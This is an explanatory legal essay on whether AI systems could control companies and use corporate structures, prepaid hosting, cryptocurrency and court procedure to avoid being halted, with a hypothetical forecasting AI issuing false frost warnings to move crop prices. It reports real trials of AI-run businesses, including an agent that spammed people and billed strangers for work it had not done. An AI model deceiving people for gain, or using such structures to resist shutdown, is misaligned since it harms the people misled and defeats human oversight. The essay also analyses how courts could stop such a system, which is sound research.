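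The English limited liability partnership (LLP) is more open to AI control because it needs no board, and both of the two members it requires can be companies. Bayern and colleagues propose that two corporate members adopt the software's acts as the partnership's own. If those members were English companies, each would have a human director. If they were Larkfield and Marlow, the structure might include no humans. Both members could also leave at the same moment, and no rule would automatically close the LLP. But a creditor could then ask a court to wind it up, and the registrar could eventually strike it off for failing to file accounts, which a member must authenticate. Bayern and colleagues conclude that an LLP that keeps its members is the most likely to succeed.

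A company can, it seems, be the sole member of a GmbH, the German limited liability company. The provision quoted to show that the member must be a natural person says only "one person or several persons", and German companies routinely own all the shares in their subsidiaries. Germany's requirement that directors be human is a firmer obstacle to AI control. It faces a constitutional challenge, although the Constitutional Court recently upheld a similar rule. Swiss law also requires human directors, and it forbids circular ownership. But a shareholder could agree to cover the directors' liability for the software's decisions, which would remove much of the directors' reason to supervise it.

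LoPucki surveyed eight jurisdictions and reported on the company form in each that is best suited to control by software. All eight require members or shareholders, which rules out a zero-member company, but they also allow another company to be the member or shareholder.

| Most hospitable form | Human the law requires | Circular ownership barred? |
|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | None | No |
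| Ras Al Khaimah (UAE) offshore company | None | Weakly |
| UK company | One director | Yes |
| Chinese LLC | One director and one supervisor | No |
| German GmbH | One director | No |
| Japanese LLC | One representative | No |
| Indian LLP | Two designated partners | No |
| Swiss LLC | One managing director | Yes |

LoPucki argues that outside Switzerland and China, the humans whom the law requires a company to have are only agents, whom the software could hire and instruct. For example, the designated partners of an Indian LLP have to file its documents and pay its penalties, but the statute gives them no say in the business. Where the law bars two local companies from owning each other, a founder could put an ownerless foreign company at the top of the ownership chain, or create a circle of ownership through companies in several countries whose governments do not collect owners' names.

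LoPucki concludes in the body of the article that software could control at least one entity form in most jurisdictions, though in some of them only through nominees or chains of companies. This is much better supported than the claim in the abstract that algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of a large majority of the entity forms in most countries. The survey does not support that claim, because it covers eight places outside the United States and only one form in each, chosen because it was the easiest, and six of the eight forms require a human somewhere.

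### The safest choice for a founder, and the rules that would miss it

The arrangement most secure in law is the one in which Maria owns Larkfield and does whatever the forecasting system recommends. Larkfield is then an ordinary single-member LLC, and nobody can argue that it does not exist. This arrangement is also the easiest of the three to halt, because Maria has all the legal power a judge could want her to use and can usually find the means to use it. A nominee has some power but little knowledge. Under cross-ownership, nobody inside the company has power or knowledge. The safest way for a founder to get that result is to use a pair of American LLCs that own each other. This rests on a much less contested reading of the statutes than the zero-member LLC does, though no court appears to have ruled on either structure.

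Amending an LLC act to require every company to have a member at all times would achieve very little, because founders would form two companies that own each other. A rule that the chain of ownership must end in a human would rule this out. A nominee or an inattentive owner would satisfy that requirement, but a judge could at least give either of them orders.

Wyoming's test of human control goes further, and a legislature could extend it to every company. Courts would then have to decide how little an owner can do and still be in control, and Bayern expects any line between autonomous and nearly autonomous companies to be very hard to draw. Someone would also have to find out which companies fail the test. Operating agreements are generally private, and a registry entry listing Marlow as Larkfield's member would not show that a program decides for both.

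## How property and contracts could keep an AI running

Someone who wants to stop the false frost warnings, and who finds nobody inside Larkfield to give orders to, might turn to the firm that built the forecasting system. Suppose that firm is Hollin, a small AI developer that trained the model and supplied it to Larkfield. A court can order Hollin to stop, and its creditors can close it down. The argument that a company makes an AI harder to halt is that Larkfield might carry on regardless:

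1. An AI system needs computing power to run.
2. Somebody has to pay for the computing power.
3. A company can hold the money and the hosting contract in its own name.
4. The company's property is separate from the developer's.
5. So action against the developer does not stop the AI.

Nobody disputes the first premise. The second has exceptions, since software can run on stolen or donated machines, and a company that owns its servers pays for electricity and a room but not for hosting. The third requires a bank and a hosting firm to accept the company as a customer. They routinely accept ordinary companies, though a bank may ask which human is behind this one. The most doubtful parts of the argument are the fourth premise and an unlisted assumption that Hollin cannot switch the model off on its own. The conclusion is also narrower than it may sound, because courts still have jurisdiction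 over the bank and the hosting firm.

### How long the money lasts

Suppose Larkfield has $400,000 in the bank, pays an independent hosting firm $20,000 a month and earns $15,000 a month from selling forecasts. It loses $5,000 a month, so the money lasts 80 months. If every customer leaves, the money lasts 20 months.

| Event | Effect on the system | How long the money lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Keeps running | 80 months |
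| Customers leave | Keeps running | 20 months |
| Hollin goes bankrupt, and Larkfield has its own copy of the model | Keeps running | 80 months |
| Hollin goes bankrupt, and the model ran on Hollin's servers | Stops when those servers stop | Larkfield keeps its $400,000 |
| The host cancels, moving costs $50,000 and a new host charges $25,000 a month | Stops until the move is complete | 35 months after the move |
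| The bank freezes the account | Stops when the paid-up hosting ends | Larkfield cannot spend it |

Larkfield makes the largest difference when Hollin goes bankrupt. If Hollin had run the forecasting business itself, the $400,000 would have been in Hollin's account, and the bankruptcy trustee would probably have cancelled the hosting within weeks to save money for creditors. Because Larkfield holds the money, the system can run for more than six years.

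If the host cancels, Larkfield is in no better position than any other customer. Hosting firms' standard terms usually let them suspend an account immediately for illegal use. The AI system cannot arrange a move while it is off, so someone else would have to move it, or a second copy would already have to be running elsewhere.

A freeze is the fastest way to cut off the money, but Larkfield could prepare for one by paying for a year's hosting in advance. This would cost $240,000 and leave $160,000 in the bank. If the account were frozen the next day, the system could keep running for twelve months unless the host cut it off. Larkfield could also ask its customers to pay into an account at another bank. Their $15,000 a month would buy three quarters of the computing power the system uses now.

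These figures depend heavily on income. If Larkfield earned $18,000 a month, the money would last 200 months, and if it earned $20,000, the money would never run out. But a founder with enough money doesn't need the system to earn anything. At today's price, $4.8 million would pay for twenty years of hosting.

### Asset partitioning

The legal basis for the fourth premise is asset partitioning, in which the law keeps separate pools of property for separate sets of creditors. The familiar half, limited liability, protects Maria's house from the farmers who sue Larkfield. The other half protects Larkfield's bank balance from people with claims against somebody else.

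If Hollin owes its lenders $10 million and is only Larkfield's supplier, the lenders can't take Larkfield's money, just as they can't take any other customer's. They can collect whatever Larkfield owes Hollin, such as an unpaid licence fee.

The separation mostly holds even if Hollin is a member of Larkfield. Under Delaware's LLC statute, a member's creditor can get a court order for any distributions the company makes to that member, but has no right to the company's property. If the operating agreement lets the forecasting system decide on distributions, and the system spends everything on servers, the creditor may never receive anything. Bankruptcy is less predictable, because some American courts have let a trustee take over a bankrupt sole member's control of an LLC, and a trustee with that power might be able to shut the system down. A founder who wanted to prevent that would therefore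 not make the developer the only member.

Court orders have a similar limit. An American injunction binds the parties to the case, the people who work for them, and outsiders who know about the order and act with them. An order that Hollin stop running its models would not bind Larkfield merely because Larkfield uses one. It might bind Larkfield if Hollin had arranged for Larkfield to carry on in its place. An order against Larkfield and its host would be a better way to halt the forecasting system.

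Asset partitioning does not protect money that should never have left the developer. If Hollin gave Larkfield the $400,000 one month before going bankrupt, the trustee could probably recover it as a fraudulent transfer. Federal law covers transfers made in the two years before bankruptcy if they were meant to keep money from creditors, or if the firm was insolvent and did not get fair value in return. State laws often cover a longer period. Courts can also disregard a company's separate legal status if its owner has treated it as a personal account. The protection is strongest for a company that somebody funded early, with money they could afford to give away, and then left alone, as Bayern's founders would do anyway.

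*Algorithmic Entities* extends the point to copies of an algorithm. If the same algorithm controls companies in three jurisdictions and a court seizes the assets of one, the others keep their money.

### Who owns the weights

So far the example has mostly assumed that Larkfield can keep using the model without Hollin. That depends on who owns the weights, where they are stored and what the licence allows, and these facts may matter more than everything else about the company.

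The argument would work as stated if Hollin had sold the weights to Larkfield outright, much as the founder hands over the software in Bayern's construction. Neither Hollin nor its creditors could then withdraw the weights.

Few developers would sell a valuable model, so Hollin would more likely keep ownership and license a copy to Larkfield, which would store it on its rented servers. The licence might allow Hollin to terminate it if Larkfield used the model unlawfully, and a court could order Hollin to do so. Any further use would then be a breach, but the model would stay on the server and keep running until somebody enforced the termination. Hollin's bankruptcy might not end the licence either. The US Bankruptcy Code lets a trustee reject a licensing contract, but the customer can choose to keep using the intellectual property for the rest of the term if it keeps paying. Larkfield would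 then have a model that nobody was maintaining or correcting.

Often the customer never receives the weights, but sends requests to the developer's servers, or to a cloud firm's, and pays for each answer. If Larkfield got its forecasts from Hollin this way, Hollin could cut it off in seconds, however much money Larkfield had, and the Bankruptcy Code would not oblige Hollin to keep its servers running. But Larkfield could still buy access to a competitor's model, and the false frost warnings could resume if the scheme to move crop prices was in the system's stored notes and instructions rather than in Hollin's weights.

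Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Hollin could not take back a published model from Larkfield or anyone else, but it would have this problem even if Larkfield had never existed.

Ownership also matters when nobody seems to own the software. Fagan proposes that an AI on a private server should belong to the server's owner, while an untraceable AI in the cloud should belong to the first person to decrypt it and take custody. Governments or charities could pay bounties for taking control of untraceable AIs that do damage, so a stranger could then profit by halting a rogue system. But the rule for untraceable software would not apply to a system that plainly belonged to Larkfield. A stranger who seized that system would be taking Larkfield's property, although a plaintiff would at least know whom to sue.

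### Whether an AI can earn its keep

In the example, Larkfield earns enough to cover three quarters of its costs, but real AI systems have so far done much worse. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI systems, began with vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven of them in the offices of AI companies and related firms. AI agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and took special requests over the chat service Slack. Andon Labs restocked the machines for a fee when an agent asked.

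One of the machines, at the headquarters of the AI developer Anthropic, was still operating after Andon Labs had moved on to shops, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. In another trial, in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, the agent was quickly manipulated, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) adds that the business went bankrupt after reporters talked the agent into giving away all its stock. It would not be hard to deprive an AI of money if customers can talk it into giving away its property.

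In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna received $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and an instruction to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, hired the staff, and watches the shop through security cameras. By August the shop had made sales but no profit. A Slashdot item citing a journalist's visit in September describes a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. In November Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, still described Luna as making the shop's daily decisions.

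Humans performed most of the legal acts. Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* reports that the two founders signed the lease, and Moneywise quotes the admission "We did have to sign the lease". The Andon Market website nevertheless calls the shop "AI-owned" and gives Luna the title of owner.

Andon Labs formally employs all the staff. When one of them had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. According to Stan, Andon Labs told Luna to look up the policy and judge whether the worker was still a good fit, and people at the lab then reviewed its recommendation and dismissed the worker.

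Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, manages human baristas. Mona advertised for a barista, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers (Fortune, 2026). It was less competent at buying supplies. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that it ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since mid-April and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left.

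Trials with less human help have produced no better results. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent took over a live phone app with 61 users, along with a bank account and a payment card. After 24 hours the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and the agent's cash had fallen from $350 to $250.50.

The same group then gave seven models $300 and a computer each for 72 hours and told them to make as much money as possible. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports no revenue. One model, Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, and then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. A company that behaved like this would give its bank and its email provider good reasons to close its accounts, so the system might well lose them before any court became involved.

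The newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, is also the closest to Larkfield's situation. Models invented businesses and tried to make a profit from them in the real world. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on November 30, with $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and web hosting for each business. The rules allowed no human help and no unsolicited sales messages. All fifteen businesses lost money. Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales and lost $503, and Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177. Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service, which would be a serious handicap for a system that had to sign its own hosting contract.

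Three days is a very short time to judge a business, and many human founders would also have sold nothing. Simulations cover longer periods. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which a model runs an imaginary vending business for a year. Andon Labs, the test's designer, estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, and Epoch AI says even the top models achieve a small fraction of skilled human performance. *MerchantBench* simulates a year of running an online store, using records of nearly 100,000 real products. The best of eight models finished with 27.3 per cent of the average net assets of the human participants.

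So an AI-controlled company would at present probably depend on its founder's money. That money could last a long time, because staying in operation is much easier than making a profit. The seven agents in the 72-hour trial spent about $2,800 on running the models, or roughly $4,000 a month each. At that rate, Larkfield's $400,000 would run one of them for more than eight years without any sales. Most of the agents spent most of their time asleep, and one slept for over 40 hours at a stretch. Bottleneck Labs counts this as a failure, but it could help an agent that only had to make its money last. Astra still had about 91 per cent of its capital at the end of the Andon Labs trial because it had done little.

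### Cryptocurrency and accomplices

The resource argument shows that a company can pay an AI's bills, but there are other ways to pay them. Bayern argues that the legal techniques add little, because an autonomous system can already do a great deal "with a single willing collaborator that is already a legal person". *Algorithmic Entities* quotes this claim and rejects it.

Suppose a sympathiser called Peter pays for the forecasting system's servers with his own card. The system needs no company, because Peter can rent more machines, sign contracts and hire people. But the money and the contracts are legally Peter's. Other people acquire claims on them if he divorces, dies or goes bankrupt, and he can also keep the money or change his mind. LoPucki's main reply is that the state can deter Peter by threatening him with prison, and his friends and relatives can put pressure on him, whereas a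 company with no human in control has nobody to threaten. LoPucki adds that almost any human would stop short of complete ruthlessness. This is a good reply if Peter is frightened or has scruples. But a committed accomplice who hides what he is doing may be harder to deal with than Larkfield, whose bank will freeze the account on the day it receives a valid order.

Money is harder to cut off in a cryptocurrency wallet than in a company's bank account. If the AI system holds the only key to the wallet, nobody can freeze the money simply by instructing a bank. Fagan describes an automated newsletter that takes payments from subscribers and could continue indefinitely without oversight, even if the record of who owned it were lost. Fagan also draws on a suggestion in Bayern's 2014 essay that banks could let accounts with no person's name on them deal with one another using a passcode.

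However, other businesses cannot rely on a customer that has only a wallet. LoPucki gives the example of an algorithm that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom. It can collect the ransom in bitcoin without a company, but it cannot lawfully use the money to lease an office, open a bank account or enforce a contract. It could invent a human identity, but that requires fraud and could always be discovered. A company would give it a lawful identity that businesses already know how to deal with, and the company could send a different human to each meeting without arousing suspicion. The recent trials fit this account fairly well, since the organisers provided the bank accounts and computers, and Andon Labs provided the lease and the employment contracts.

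Only a company can give an AI system bank accounts, enforceable contracts, land and employees that belong to no human. The bank account helps the authorities as much as it helps the system. Enforceable contracts matter more. A host that takes a year's payment from an anonymous wallet and then switches off the server risks little, but if it did the same to Larkfield, the company could sue for breach of contract. (Whether Larkfield could use the courts to resist a halt is a separate question.) The threat of a lawsuit might make a host slower to act on a farmer's complaint, but it would be unlikely to delay compliance with a court order.

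Owning a building could make a larger difference. If Larkfield bought a small one and put its own servers inside, no hosting firm could cancel its service, though the system would still depend on an electricity supplier and an internet connection. Employees could replace failed disks and restart the system after a power cut. They would also know where the machines were and how to turn them off, so a judge could order them to do it. A company that held its reserves in cryptocurrency could sign contracts as a legal person while keeping most of its money where no bank could freeze it.

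## Whether an AI-controlled company could resist a halt in court

*How to Sue a Robot* (Michalski, 2018) explains that a robot is property, so it can neither sue nor be sued. The same is true of the forecasting system, but Larkfield can sue in its own name. A plaintiff in a US federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A company that has lost its servers or its customers can easily show one, whoever or whatever decided to sue.

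### Suing the host

Suppose the farmers complain to Larkfield's hosting firm, and the firm switches off the servers without waiting for a court order. Larkfield could sue for breach of contract. It might well lose, because hosting terms usually allow suspension for illegal use. If it won, the court would usually award money, such as the $50,000 cost of moving to another host in the earlier example, and the old servers would stay off.

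To get them switched on again before a trial, Larkfield would need a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order requiring or forbidding an action. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), it would have to show that it was likely to win, that it was likely to suffer harm that money could not repair, that the balance of hardship favoured it, and that the order would serve the public interest. Its case would be strongest if a host were about to erase the only copy of the weights. But a judge could protect the weights by ordering the host to keep the files without running them. Larkfield's legal objections are therefore much stronger against deletion than against a reversible halt.

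If the host acts because a court ordered it to, Larkfield has hardly any claim, since contract law generally excuses parties from performing when a court order prevents them from doing so.

### Constitutional rights

If a regulator or state attorney general seeks the halt, Larkfield can also invoke the US Constitution, which does not bind a private host. The Fourteenth Amendment, adopted after the Civil War, forbids states to deprive any "person" of life, liberty or property without due process of law. *We the Corporations* (Winkler, 2018) describes how Roscoe Conkling, a former senator who had helped to draft the amendment, told the Supreme Court in 1882 that the drafters had meant to include companies. This was untrue, but the justices soon accepted that companies were persons under the amendment. In *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad*, according to an account from Stanford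 Law School, the chief justice said the court did not wish to hear argument on the question. By 1912, Winkler reports, the court had decided 312 Fourteenth Amendment cases about companies and 28 about African Americans.

| Protection | Do companies have it? | Leading case | Use to Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due process and equal protection | Yes | *Santa Clara* (1886) | Notice and a hearing, normally before officials take its property |
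| No unreasonable searches | Yes | *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) | A ground for challenging a seizure of its servers |
| Free speech | Yes | *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) | A ground for challenging a ban on publishing forecasts |
| Privilege against self-incrimination | No | *Hale*; *Wilson v. United States* (1911) | None, so a court can demand its logs |
| Privileges of a citizen in other states | No | *Paul v. Virginia* (1869) | None, so other states can treat it less well than their own companies |

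Nobody has tested whether a company without members has all the rights in the first three rows. Winkler finds that the justices have usually treated a company as an association that asserts its members' rights, and have relied much less on the idea that the company is itself a person. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), for instance, a chain of craft shops owned by the religious family that founded it won a religious exemption under a federal statute. Larkfield has no members whose beliefs or opinions it could assert.

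Robinson (2016) argues in *Constitutional Personhood* that the Supreme Court has no consistent test for who holds which right, and proposes asking what the right is for and whether the claimant fits that purpose. On that test, Larkfield's claim to free speech looks doubtful, though a judge might answer that the right also protects the people who read its forecasts. Free speech would not protect deliberately false warnings issued to move prices. Larkfield's claim to due process is stronger, because it has property, and the Court was protecting companies' property long before it gave them rights of personal liberty such as free speech.

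Due process mostly gives Larkfield a right to delay. Before officials take its servers, it can insist on seeing the case against it and responding, and this might take weeks. Once it has lost, it has no right to go on issuing false frost warnings. In an emergency, it may not even get the delay. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors wanted to destroy poultry they considered rotten, and the company storing it demanded a hearing first. The Supreme Court held that the city could destroy the food at once, because the company could sue for damages afterwards if the food had been sound. Stopping a computer process is less drastic than destroying poultry, since somebody can start it again. Under the modern test, from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and the government's reasons for haste.

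A company could claim a right to continue only if there were no legal ground for the halt. Suppose the system has issued no false warnings yet, but researchers who have studied it believe it soon will. Unless some statute lets a regulator act on that belief, a judge may have nothing to enforce, and Larkfield would probably win. This is a serious obstacle to stopping a dangerous AI early, but Maria would have had the same defence if she had traded in her own name.

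### An emergency order from Monday to the hearing

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) complain in *Law at the Speed of AI* that courts answer questions about AI agents slowly and after the fact. This is a fair description of lawsuits over who should pay for harm, but courts issue emergency orders much more quickly.

Suppose the farmers' lawyer asks a federal judge for a temporary restraining order. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* (Elias, Muller and colleagues, 2026), allow the judge to issue one without notice to the other side. The farmers must present sworn facts that clearly show they would suffer immediate and irreparable harm before Larkfield could be heard. Their lawyer must also certify any efforts to give notice and explain why the judge should not require it. If the system could copy itself to another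 host within minutes of a warning, that would be a good reason. The farmers must also put up security to cover Larkfield's losses if the order proves wrong. Larkfield earns about $7,000 from forecasts in two weeks.

The order must describe what it forbids or requires in reasonable detail. An order to stop issuing frost warnings would leave the system running and able to find another way to move crop prices. An order to stop every process on a particular set of servers would halt it, but the farmers would first have to find those servers, which could easily take longer than the court proceedings.

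If the order names both Larkfield and the host, and the host receives it at noon, the system can be off that afternoon. Larkfield's constitutional rights have not delayed the farmers so far. Larkfield can then ask the judge to lift the order on two days' notice, or less if the judge agrees, so it might get a hearing by Thursday. Unless the judge lifts it, the order lasts for up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it by the same period for good cause. The farmers must win a preliminary injunction before the order expires, and the court can't grant one without notice to Larkfield. Larkfield can appeal the injunction, but it stays in force unless a court agrees to suspend it. Court delays now hurt Larkfield because the system can stay off throughout.

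A halt takes much longer if the order names only Larkfield. The registered agent accepts the papers on Monday and forwards them to an email address that the system reads. Nobody who could type the command knows about the order, and two or three weeks may pass before the judge accepts that Larkfield will not obey.

The farmers could also lose time by suing in the wrong court. A federal court can hear a dispute under state law only if the two sides are citizens of different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. For this purpose, an LLC is a citizen of every state its members are citizens of. A company with no members has no identifiable citizenship, and if two LLCs own each other, each one's citizenship depends on the other's. The farmers could avoid this problem by suing in state court or bringing a claim under federal law.

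### A lawyer, and somebody to instruct one

The forecasting system might write excellent legal arguments, but it could not file them. In *Her Oceans v. Community Outreach Behavioral Services, Inc* (2021), the registered agent of a small nonprofit corporation sued on its behalf in the US District Court for the District of Idaho. She was not a lawyer, so the judge did not let her represent it. He relied on *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), in which the Supreme Court observed that companies have been able to appear in federal courts only through licensed lawyers for "the better part of two centuries". The judge also refused to waive Her Oceans' court fee for poverty, because a company may be insolvent but does not need food or shelter. He let it pay $100 a month and gave it sixty days to find a lawyer.

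Courts don't appoint a lawyer for a company that has none. In *Zamzam v. Commissioner IRS* (2002), the Fourth Circuit refused to appoint one for a doctor's corporation and dismissed the corporation's appeal. If Larkfield failed to find a lawyer, it would lose its own lawsuits and the farmers could win theirs by default.

With $400,000 in the bank, Larkfield could probably hire somebody. But the Idaho judge also quoted *Osborn v. Bank of the United States* (1824), which requires a company's lawyer to have the company's authority. Larkfield's operating agreement treats the system's signed outputs as the company's decisions, so on Bayern's view a signed instruction to fight the case would be enough. A judge who doubted that clause could refuse to hear the lawyer. Maria could reduce the risk by hiring a law firm before she withdrew and instructing it to oppose any attempt at a halt, though somebody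 would still have to decide later whether to settle or appeal. (Delaware's 2026 draft bill for AI-managed companies would let only the member sue in the company's name.)

The judge may also ask who owns the company. When federal jurisdiction depends on the parties' citizenship, the federal rules now require an LLC to name its members, whose citizenship counts as its own. In 2022 the chief judge of the federal trial court in Delaware went further and ordered LLCs appearing before him to name their owners all the way up the chain of ownership. If Larkfield answered truthfully that it had no members, the farmers' lawyer would argue that it had dissolved on the ninetieth day. A company that wants to avoid that argument has a strong reason to stay out of court.

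Hiring a lawyer also gives the court a person against whom it can enforce its orders. An injunction against a company binds its lawyers once they know of it, and a lawyer who helped the company evade one would risk jail and losing their licence. The lawyer would have to stop helping the software, but probably couldn't shut it down.

### Contempt with nobody to jail

Disobeying a court order is contempt of court. Judges use civil contempt to force obedience or to compensate the other side, and criminal contempt to punish. Against a company, both usually work by threatening its managers. *Wilson v. United States*, the 1911 case in the table, also held that an order to a corporation is an order to the people who run it. A court can therefore punish those people if they know of the order and fail to do what they can to obey it.

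The First Circuit's *Parker v. United States* (1942) shows how this works and how slow it can be. Howard Parker was the treasurer and sole shareholder of Green Valley Creamery, a Massachusetts milk dealer that owed money to a federal marketing scheme. In November 1937 a court ordered the company to pay. Over the following years, Parker had it sell all its milk to another company he dominated, for a total of about $47,000 less than the milk cost, so its books balanced only if it ignored the debt. By March 1940 it owed $41,722. In January 1941 the trial judge ordered Parker to jail until the company complied.

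The appeals court set that order aside because jailing Parker could not make Green Valley do "something it is no longer capable of doing". It told the trial judge to fine Parker personally for the loss his disobedience had caused, and to jail him if he did not pay. More than four years had passed since the first order, and a known human had been in charge the whole time.

At Larkfield, the forecasting system could copy Parker's method by moving money to Marlow, and the judge would have nobody to fine for it. The court could not hold Parker's second company in contempt because the government had never made it a party, so the farmers' lawyer should ask that any order against Larkfield also name Marlow.

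When one officer of an organization is out of reach, courts look for another, but a zero-member LLC controlled by software has no other officer to pursue. In *United States v. Miller* (1980), a church had failed to produce documents after one of its trustees resigned, and the judge threatened to imprison its president until he directed the church to comply. The government can also name the person in charge from the start. In 1946 it sued both the United Mine Workers and the union's president, John L. Lewis, in the case that reached the US Supreme Court as *United States v. United Mine Workers*.

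The remaining option is to penalize the company itself. Fortune (2015) lists fines, voided contracts, exclusion from markets, outside supervision and, at the extreme, closure, and argues that fines deter companies because most exist to make money. Whether a fine would deter Larkfield depends on how its system weighs money against its other goals. Even if it didn't, a fine of $10,000 a day would exhaust Larkfield's $400,000 in forty days, after which the company couldn't pay its host. An account freeze would work faster, but neither measure would reach prepaid hosting or cryptocurrency.

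So the court has nobody to jail, but the company causes this gap in the available sanctions only if a human would otherwise have been answerable. A judge could have jailed Maria for refusing to stop the system if she had run it in her own name. If the system had instead rented its servers anonymously with bitcoin, the court would still have had nobody to jail, and it would also have had no registered agent or bank account to start from.

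### Who could carry out the order

A judge does not need anyone inside Larkfield to cooperate. If a party fails to do something a judgment requires, Rule 70 of the federal rules lets the court appoint someone else to do it at that party's expense, with the same legal effect as if the party had done it. A court-appointed engineer could stop the process, or sign a letter cancelling the hosting contract in Larkfield's name. In federal procedure, a judgment includes any order that a party can appeal, so the rule probably applies once the court grants a preliminary injunction. Until then, the farmers have to rely on the host.

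A court can also appoint a receiver, a person who takes control of a company's property while a case continues. This is the most direct remedy for a company with no humans in it, because it puts a person in charge. The receiver would have the legal authority to switch off the AI, but might not have the passwords to do so.

The hosting firm can shut down Larkfield's servers without the passwords by cutting the power. This makes it by far the best recipient for an order, and the farmers should name it as a defendant if they have a claim against it. If they don't, the judge may still be able to order it to help. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a phone company that had done nothing wrong to help investigators record the numbers a suspect dialled. A host that kept the servers running after learning of the injunction would also risk being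 held in contempt for acting in concert with Larkfield.

An order to the bank stops payments, but the system keeps running until its prepaid hosting ends. The registered agent can do even less. The judge in the Her Oceans case thought Mrs Frost could hire a lawyer for the corporation, but a commercial agent that accepts papers for thousands of companies has no access to their servers and usually no authority beyond forwarding the post. Delivering papers to the agent does count as notice to Larkfield, so Larkfield cannot delay the farmers' case by being impossible to find.

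If Larkfield owned its building and servers, there would be no hosting firm for a court to order to shut them down. If it also had no employees to turn off the machines, marshals could seize them or the electricity supplier could disconnect the building. Both are slower than a phone call to a hosting firm, so the company's property would make a halt harder even if a judge were willing to order one.

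### Air Canada's chatbot

Larkfield might argue that the forecasting system, not the company, issued the false warnings. Air Canada made a similar argument before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on the airline's website told Moffatt that a passenger could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page of the website said the airline did not accept claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

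The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Moffatt won $812.02, including interest and fees.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a small-claims ruling that binds no other court, and Air Canada never explained its argument. The result is still conventional. Sookman (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools, and it matches the American rule that software is an instrument of whoever uses it. Blycha and colleagues mention it alongside *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California let a claim proceed that a company selling AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. Both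 judges treated a company as the legal person that could be held responsible.

The ruling would defeat Larkfield's argument, but it would not close the sanction gap. Air Canada has managers who will make sure that a judgment is paid and the chatbot is corrected. Larkfield has no such managers, so the farmers could collect only as much of its money as they can reach.

### Proving what a company intended

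Because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, Rivers could hold Air Canada liable for not taking reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, without deciding whether anybody meant to mislead Moffatt. Fraud and most serious crimes require intent or knowledge, and courts ordinarily attribute to a company what its employees and managers intended or knew. For example, Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The state can look for evidence of that knowledge in what OpenAI's staff wrote to each other, but Larkfield has no staff whose messages could provide such evidence.

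A prosecutor could start with what Maria expected when she set up the system. If she expected it to manipulate prices, her intent while she was the sole member was also Larkfield's. If she didn't expect it but should have, that would support a negligence claim. Blycha and colleagues point out that a defendant only has to have been able to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happened. They add that published incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions make such harm easier to foresee.

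If Maria was innocent, the prosecutor would have to rely on the system's records. Suppose the logs show that Larkfield bet on rising crop prices an hour before each false frost warning and sold an hour after it, and that the system's stored notes describe the plan. Juries regularly infer a human's intent from evidence like this. Larkfield could not withhold the logs as incriminating, because companies have no privilege against self-incrimination. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Absence of Rights* (2016) says a court can demand a company's documents even if they also incriminate its officers.

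It is harder to show that the system's plan amounts to intent on the company's part. If a program is only a tool, it has no intent to attribute, just as a typewriter has no intent to defame anyone. The prosecutor's best reply is that Larkfield's operating agreement makes the system's decisions the company's own, and that a company cannot adopt the decision to publish a false warning without also adopting the reason for it. That seems a good argument, but it would be new, and a criminal court might refuse to extend the law that way without a statute.

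The farmers can leave that argument to the prosecutor. A court generally does not need proof that anyone meant the warnings to be false in order to issue an injunction against them, or to hold a company in civil contempt if it keeps issuing them.

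## Dissolving the company as a way to stop the AI

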